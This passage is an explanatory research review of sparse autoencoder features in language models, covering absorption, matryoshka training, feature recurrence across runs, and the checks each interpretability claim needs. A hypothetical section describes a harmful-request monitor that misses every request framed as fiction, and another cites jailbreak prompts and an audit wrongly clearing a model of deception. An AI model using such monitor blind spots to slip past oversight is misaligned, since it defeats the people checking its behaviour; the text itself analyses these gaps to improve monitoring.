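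It is unclear why either penalty works so well on first letters. Both act on a feature and its nearest neighbour. But Chanin and colleagues found that the features that absorb first letters in Gemma 2 2B usually have a similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter's probe. The average BatchTopK feature has a neighbour with a similarity of 0.33. The nearest neighbour of the "short" feature is therefore probably not the "starts with S" feature, and the penalty would seldom push those two apart directly.

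Similar directions are also not always a fault. In the example of a circle covered by six features, adjacent features have a similarity of 0.5 because they represent nearby points, and either penalty would push them apart. Jin and colleagues warn that C²R may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions. When they removed the similarity factor or the restriction to nearest neighbours, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction became much worse.

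### Encoders that search

Another approach changes the encoder. *Matching pursuit*, an established method in signal processing, chooses features one at a time:

1. Take the dot product of the activation with every decoder direction, and activate the feature with the largest result.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution from the activation.
3. Repeat with what is left.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses this procedure as the encoder of an SAE. It can find concepts that a standard encoder misses, such as the second one in the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, where the true strengths were 1, 0.4 and 0:

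| Step | First concept | Second concept | Third concept | Feature chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | First |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Second |

After the encoder subtracts the first concept, it can detect the second. The values 0.8 and 0.3 are slightly too low, but both features activate.

Training with this search still rewards absorption. Suppose the child's decoder direction has become (u + v)/√2. On an input with both concepts, the child's feature gives 1.41 and the parent's gives 1, so the encoder selects the child's. Subtracting its contribution leaves nothing, so the parent's feature stays silent. Using one feature instead of two saves a step, which helps whenever the number of steps is limited.

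A better search can improve reconstruction without helping the SAE learn the true features. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, matching-pursuit SAEs did this by exploiting noise from the overlap between directions, which suggests that more flexible encoders can easily overfit. The toy example with three known directions therefore shows what the search can do with a correct decoder, but training may not produce one.

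### Reusing features from earlier runs

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, start with a trained Matryoshka SAE and try to identify the general features that matter most to the model. They score each feature in the innermost level by multiplying its value by how sensitive the model's next-token loss is to a change along the feature's decoder direction. They keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90 per cent of the total score, copy those features' encoder rows into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch. Then they repeat the process.

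After seven rounds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at a width of about 65,000, 197 features were in both of the last two sets. These features became the core of new SAEs. A control SAE had 197 random encoder rows as its core instead. Training soon drove the random features towards silence, while the distilled features stayed active.

Freezing the encoder rows should make new absorption harder, because a parent's row can no longer change from u to u − v. However, any exceptions the row had already learned are frozen too. The biases aren't frozen, so a core feature's threshold can still rise.

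The new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, and less absorption was among the clearest gains. But their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. The main version exempts the core from the limit on active features, which gives it an advantage, although a version without the exemption showed similar trends. Finding the core takes seven full training runs, and the core contains only 0.3 per cent of the SAE's features.

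### Hedging in the inner levels

Chanin and colleagues point out that the inner levels of Matryoshka SAEs are in effect narrow SAEs, so they are more prone to hedging, the mixing of correlated concepts.

Hedging adds a share of each child's direction to a parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts one. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two cancel out by multiplying each inner level's loss by a weight β. They tested this on a parent present in 25 per cent of inputs, with three children that each appeared in 15 per cent of the inputs containing the parent. The SAE had a single inner level with one feature:

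| Weight of the inner level | What the parent's encoder row learns |
|---|---|
| 0 (an ordinary SAE) | The parent minus some of each child |
| 0.25 | Almost exactly the parent |
| Very large | The parent plus some of each child |

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features and five levels on Gemma 2 2B, with ten training runs per setting. The outermost level always had a weight of 1, and each inner level had a fixed fraction of the weight of the level just outside it. A fraction of 0.75 gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32. SAEs trained with these weights kept absorption low and did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, probing and a test of whether ablating a concept's features affects only that concept. On a related test that uses ablation to remove misleading correlations, higher fractions did better, and the researchers could not fully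 explain why.

They don't expect this to eliminate either problem, because one weight can't always balance all of a parent's children. They suggest learning a separate balance for each feature.

If the aim is to avoid misses, hedging between a parent and child is probably the less harmful problem, because a "dog" feature that contains some "labrador" responds more strongly to labradors. But hedging between anti-correlated concepts can still silence features in the inner levels.

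### Do lower absorption scores mean fewer misses?

When Tian and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths at an L0 close to 80, the wider Matryoshka SAEs were less sensitive, as with other designs. This suggests that absorption doesn't cause most misses, because Karvonen and colleagues found that the absorption scores of Matryoshka SAEs rise only slightly with width. The sensitivity results were too noisy to rank the designs, so Matryoshka SAEs may still miss fewer inputs than others of the same width.

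These findings are compatible because they concern different features. The absorption score covers the features for 26 letters, which are very general concepts that a Matryoshka SAE is likely to place in an inner level, where they are protected from absorption. Tian and colleagues sampled from all the features that passed their filters, and many of those would come from the outer levels, which have less protection or none. Nested levels also don't correct a threshold that is too high or add a feature for a concept that lacks one.

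The absorption score can improve even if the main feature doesn't. Suppose the main S feature supplies 0.5 of the letter's direction on some word and other features also supply 0.5, for a SAEBench score of 0.5. If a penalty on similar directions cuts the other features' contribution to 0.1, the score falls to 0.17, although the main feature is no more active. Reporting the main feature's recall alongside the absorption score would show whether this happens.

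Papers on newer designs also use first-letter tasks to measure absorption. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption than TopK on Gemma 2 2B at L0 values from 8 to 64, with a similar amount of splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains SAEs to learn hierarchies of features, also measures both absorption and splitting on these tasks.

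There is some evidence from concepts other than letters. Bussmann and colleagues gave a classifier the single most useful SAE feature for each of 35 tasks, such as recognising a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested. This is more encouraging than the letter scores alone, because a feature that missed most texts with its concept would do badly here. But the test averages each feature's activity over the whole text, so a feature can do well even if it fires on only a few of the tokens where its concept appears.

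Which of these methods a researcher can use depends on the public collection they choose. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Tian and colleagues tested have up to a million features, but they are JumpReLU SAEs without nested levels. The SAEBench collection includes Matryoshka SAEs, but only with up to about 65,000 features.

### Tests with known true features

Tests on artificial data don't rely on letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built *SynthSAEBench*, argue that benchmarks on language models are also too noisy to tell improved designs apart.

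*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test the benchmarks. It trains 35 SAEs, five designs at seven values of L0, and adds some deliberately bad ones and a perfect one made from the true features. One of the bad SAEs has its decoder directions shuffled among the features, so each feature fires exactly as before but adds the wrong direction. A benchmark meant to detect missed inputs should give this SAE the same score as the original, while one meant to test the decoder should give it a much lower score.

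A harsher test casts doubt on both Matryoshka SAEs and older designs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) places 3,200 true features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. The SAEs had the correct width and L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

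This is probably harder than the problem SAEs face in a language model. If 20 features are present at strength 1, random overlaps in 100 dimensions add noise of about √(19/100) = 0.44 to the reading of each one. In the 768 dimensions of *SynthSAEBench*, the same calculation gives 0.16. But Bussmann's toy model is much too easy in this respect, since it has as many dimensions as true features and so needs no superposition. The success there shows that nested levels can stop absorption when the SAE can find the true features.

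## Which claims about a model can rest on a single feature?

None of these training methods removes every gap, so anyone who relies on a feature has to consider whether missed inputs would undermine their particular claim. A feature that misses half of the inputs it should respond to is unreliable for detection, but it can still help a researcher discover something new about the model.

### When silence means "absent"

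Suppose a company monitors a chatbot with a feature for harmful requests. It tests the feature on 1,000 harmful requests, and all 50 misses turn out to be of one subtype, requests framed as fiction:

| Harmful requests | Number | Detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed as fiction | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The feature misses every harmful request that uses the fiction framing, so anyone who discovers that framing gets through every time. If the feature instead missed 5 per cent of requests at random, someone who sent five harmful requests would have about one chance in three million of getting them all past it. The 95 per cent recall also depends on the mix of requests. If half of all harmful requests used the fiction framing, recall would drop to 50 per cent.

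A feature's silence can be weaker evidence of a harmless request than it looks. Suppose the feature never fires on harmless requests or on any request framed as fiction. Suppose also that one request in 100 is harmful overall, but only about one in 2,000 is harmful among those on which the feature is silent. Silence then cuts the risk by a factor of about 20 on average, but not at all for a request framed as fiction, because the feature is silent on all of those.

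AUC, a common summary score, also hides the problem. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so a perfect classifier gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. This feature scores 95 per cent of harmful requests above every harmless one and the rest level with the harmless ones, so its AUC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

### Features against probes

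Someone who knows in advance which concept to look for can label examples and train a linear probe instead. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ones built on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. They trained the SAE classifiers with logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The methods that used raw activations included logistic regression and small neural networks.

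Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task on separate validation data, which avoids favouring SAEs by trying many and reporting the best test score. They did this first without SAE classifiers among the options and then with them. An SAE classifier scored best in validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no meaningful benefit when training examples were few, one class was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong.

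In a task similar to the fiction example, classifiers had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. One feature did this in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase. The researchers first suspected that the SAE classifier relied on irrelevant features, but cutting it from eight features to the one with the most relevant label raised its French score by only 0.024.

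A feature may also fire early in a text and be silent by the last token, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. On a sample of the tasks, this raised the share that SAE classifiers won from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the share fell to 8.7 per cent once the competing probes could also use the whole text. Results improved slightly with newer SAE designs, but the trend across eight designs, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka, was not statistically significant.

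In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on harmful intent. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The hardest test used new datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous text.

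The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the hardest test. The best single feature couldn't separate the training data. A classifier with around 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less room than a full probe to learn accidental patterns. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of basic concepts in the model, or that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all, but they couldn't tell which. This result and negative results from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

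A linear probe can also miss a subtype of harmful prompt, but an AUC of 0.999 means that any subtype it can't tell from harmless requests makes up at most about 0.2 per cent of the harmful prompts in the test set. It could still miss subtypes that the test set lacks.

### What ablation leaves behind

Researchers often ablate a feature to find out whether a model uses a concept. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write out what this does to the activation. If feature i has the value zᵢ and the decoder direction dᵢ, ablation gives

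a′ = a − zᵢdᵢ

Ablating a single feature removes only that feature's contribution to the activation. If other features also contribute to the concept's direction, their contributions remain, and so does any part of that direction in the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error.

In the toy model of partial absorption, the parent concept was at full strength in both of these cases:

| Input | Parent's direction before ablation | Removed with the parent's feature | Left in the activation |
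|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

If the parent occurs without the child four fifths of the time, ablating the general feature removes 84 per cent of the parent's direction on average, but most of the direction remains whenever the child is present. Under full absorption, as with "short", the ablation removes none of it in those cases.

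If ablating a feature changes the model's output, that is good evidence that the model uses the feature's contribution on those inputs, but an unchanged output is much weaker evidence that the model ignores the concept.

Liu and Deng's experiments illustrate when a claim can rest on a single feature. They looked for features whose decoder directions clearly promote a group of related words, and ablated up to 100 of them in each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they ablated other features that fired at the same position and had decoder directions of similar length. The word-promoting feature had the larger effect on the promoted word in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The median change in the word's score was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

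This is convincing evidence about what these features do when they fire. But the researchers tested each feature on the text that activates it most strongly, so the experiment provides no information about texts that contain the concept without activating the feature.

Even ablating every related feature might not be enough. Smith and colleagues trained probes for harmful intent on the reconstructions of Gemma Scope SAEs and compared them with probes trained on the full activations. The reconstruction probes' AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts but 0.048 lower on new prompts. Some of the information that helps a probe generalise was therefore in the reconstruction error, and ablating features would not remove it.

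Missed inputs matter less for steering, which means turning a feature *on* to push the model's output towards a concept. The researcher adds the feature's decoder direction to the activation, whether or not the encoder would have detected the concept. In the simplest toy model of absorption, the parent feature's decoder direction stayed correct even though the feature missed a fifth of the parent concept's occurrences. A feature can therefore be a poor detector and still work for steering.

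### Circuits with missing parts

A circuit explains how a model gets from an input to an output, often as a graph whose nodes are features and whose links show how strongly one feature influences another. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A feature for words that rhyme with "it" and a feature for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions also supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme.

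If a claim only requires a feature to fire on certain inputs, it isn't weakened when the feature misses others, but such misses can weaken claims that a circuit is complete or that the model skips a step.

Splitting can hide a step in two ways. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the model's answer. If ten features share that contribution on the same input, each node contributes 0.1, and a rule that removes nodes below 0.2 deletes the concept from the graph. If instead a different feature fires in each of ten texts, every graph has a strong node, but it is a different node each time. Averaged over the texts, each feature contributes only 0.1, so the shared step is easy to overlook.

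Lindsey and colleagues deal with this by manually grouping features with related meanings and similar roles. This restores the full contribution of 1.0 if the group contains all the pieces. But people choose the members largely by reading the texts that activate each feature, and an absorbing feature looks unrelated. For example, nobody would put a feature for the word "short" in a group for "starts with S". The graph would then seem to go straight from the word to its first letter, as if the model had memorised the answer, even though the activation contains the general S direction and the model uses it.

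Liu and Deng avoid the problem of choosing texts by using only the model's weights to find features that direct attention. An attention head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Liu and Deng simulate this with features in place of tokens. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten largest shares add up to more than 0.95. In Gemma 2 9B, 54 per cent of features are query specialists, compared with 10 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

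The Llama SAEs are twice as wide, and Liu and Deng suggest that splitting explains part of the difference. If a narrow SAE has one feature with decoder direction x, and a wider SAE represents x with two features, αx and (1 − α)x, each of the two gets only a fraction of the original score and may fall short of the threshold.

However, this derivation leaves out a step of their method, which rescales every decoder direction to a standard size before scoring it. After rescaling, αx and x are identical, so this kind of split wouldn't lower the score. Splits that change the direction would. Suppose a head responds only to u, and one feature points along u while others mix u with directions for particular contexts. Suppose also that there are 100 possible targets, of which one matches u and the others score zero:

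| Feature's similarity to u | Score for the matching target | Sum of the ten largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.97 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.41 |

Only the first feature passes, although all of them contribute to the same computation. Liu and Deng didn't measure whether this happens in Llama, so it remains a hypothesis. They also point out that a wider SAE gives each feature more possible targets, which lowers the largest shares even without splitting.

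### Do the same features come back?

A stronger claim is that a feature is one of the model's own units, meaning that the model itself uses the concept and the feature isn't just an artifact of the SAE. If so, a second SAE trained on the same model should usually learn it too.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights. Each SAE had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once comparing encoder rows and once comparing decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

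Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features. Among nine SAEs, an average of about 35 per cent of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them.

Features that recurred had better labels on average, but some features that did not recur were also easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur when the SAE is retrained. One feature that did not recur responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who wanted to detect such citations could therefore find a good feature after one training run and no close match after another.

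The overlap fell as SAEs got wider and as more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because it becomes less common when more features can be active. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. This fits the close agreement Leask and colleagues found between GPT-2 SAEs of the same width.

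Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Finding similar features in two of these SAEs is therefore weaker evidence than finding them in two independent runs.

Good performance doesn't show that an SAE has found stable units either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, varying the amount of fresh data but not the number of training steps. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction and the accuracy of the best single feature on probing tasks were already close to the full-data version at 5 million tokens. Yet only 2 per cent of the features had a strict match in the full-data SAE, and only 29 per cent did at 50 million tokens.

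Ghosh and colleagues also prove when SAEs should learn matching features. The SAEs must have the same training objective, the smaller sample must represent the data well, and training must approach the best possible solution. All the best solutions must also contain the same features. If they don't, more data can improve an SAE without making its features more reproducible. A full circle, like the one in the discussion of manifolds, doesn't meet this last condition.

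Something similar may explain many of the features that don't recur. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features carry little information for reconstruction or prediction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. The model could then have real structure in such a subspace even though each SAE divides it differently. A claim about the subspace would hold up better than one about a single feature.

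However, recurrence across runs doesn't prove that a feature is a natural unit, because different runs can produce the same error if training rewards it. In Chanin's toy model, absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so a parent feature with a gap for its child could recur in every run.

### Discovering what nobody was looking for

The negative results on detection all concern concepts that researchers chose beforehand. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tasks are the wrong place to look for the value of SAEs. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, such as whether a text mentions dogs, other methods work well. For steering, too, a large comparison by Wu and colleagues found that prompting the model worked better than using SAE features. But probes and prompts are less helpful when researchers are trying to discover the concept.

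They describe a method by Movva and colleagues for finding out, for instance, what makes people click on a headline:

1. Train an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts.
2. Select the features whose values best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model label those features, and treat each label as a hypothesis.

This SAE-based method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Movva and colleagues also applied SAEs to data on people's choices between language models' answers. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

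Missed inputs do less damage here because the feature is only a starting point. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 headlines contain a concept that adds 10 clicks on average, and that a feature fires on a random half of those 200 and nowhere else. The headlines where it fires get an average of 10 extra clicks, while the other 900 get an average of 1.1 because 100 of them also contain the concept. The difference is 8.9 clicks instead of 10, so the feature still stands out. Once the feature has a label, a researcher can search all the headlines for the concept directly and no longer needs the feature. Peng and colleagues also argue that it matters less here if a feature fires on only some of the headlines with its concept, because later tests can catch the problem.

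Both groups that reported negative results on detection also made useful discoveries with features. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating their harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so they had to correct the data. They aren't sure they would have noticed the imbalance using linear probes alone.

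Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that often did not match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25 per cent of them. On the wrongly labelled sentences, a classifier that used only this feature did better than one with 128 features, and both did better than logistic regression on the raw activations. A classifier with a single feature is probably less able to fit wrong labels.

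These discoveries didn't require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues later used ordinary logistic regression to find the same problems in both of their case studies. In one case, they ran the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at what it responded to most. An SAE has the advantage of offering many separate candidates, whereas a single classifier gives one direction that may mix several.

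The argument for discovery covers only what researchers find. If an auditor reads through the features active in a model and sees none related to deception, the conclusion that the model isn't being deceptive again relies on the absence of an active feature. The SAE may have no feature for the relevant concept, or the feature may have failed to activate on this input.

### The checks each claim needs

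For detection, the most important check is recall on each subtype that matters, including other languages and unusual formats. This takes more examples than measuring overall recall. In the earlier example, a random sample of 100 harmful requests would contain only about five framed as fiction. Even if a feature detects all 30 examples of a subtype, its true miss rate could be close to 10 per cent. To rule out a miss rate above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the feature has to detect all of 300 examples.

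When an ablation has no effect, a researcher can train a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe still detects the concept, the ablation was incomplete. The researcher should then remove the concept's direction from the whole activation, including the reconstruction error, much as Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the decoder direction for "short". This can damage other concepts that overlap with the removed direction, so the researcher should compare the result with removing a random direction and check that unrelated abilities remain intact.

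| Claim | Checks |
|---|---|
| The feature is silent, so the concept is absent | Recall by subtype; a linear probe on the same inputs; texts chosen without using the feature |
| Ablating the feature has no effect, so the model doesn't use the concept | A new probe after ablation; removal of the whole direction; inputs on which the feature was silent |
| These features form the complete circuit | Ablation of the whole group; a search for other features that supply the same direction; the contribution of the reconstruction error |
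| The feature is a natural unit of the model | SAEs with different seeds and widths; matching encoder rows as well as decoder directions; the same meaning on several kinds of text |
| The feature reveals an unexpected concept | New data labelled for the concept without the feature; a comparison with simpler methods |
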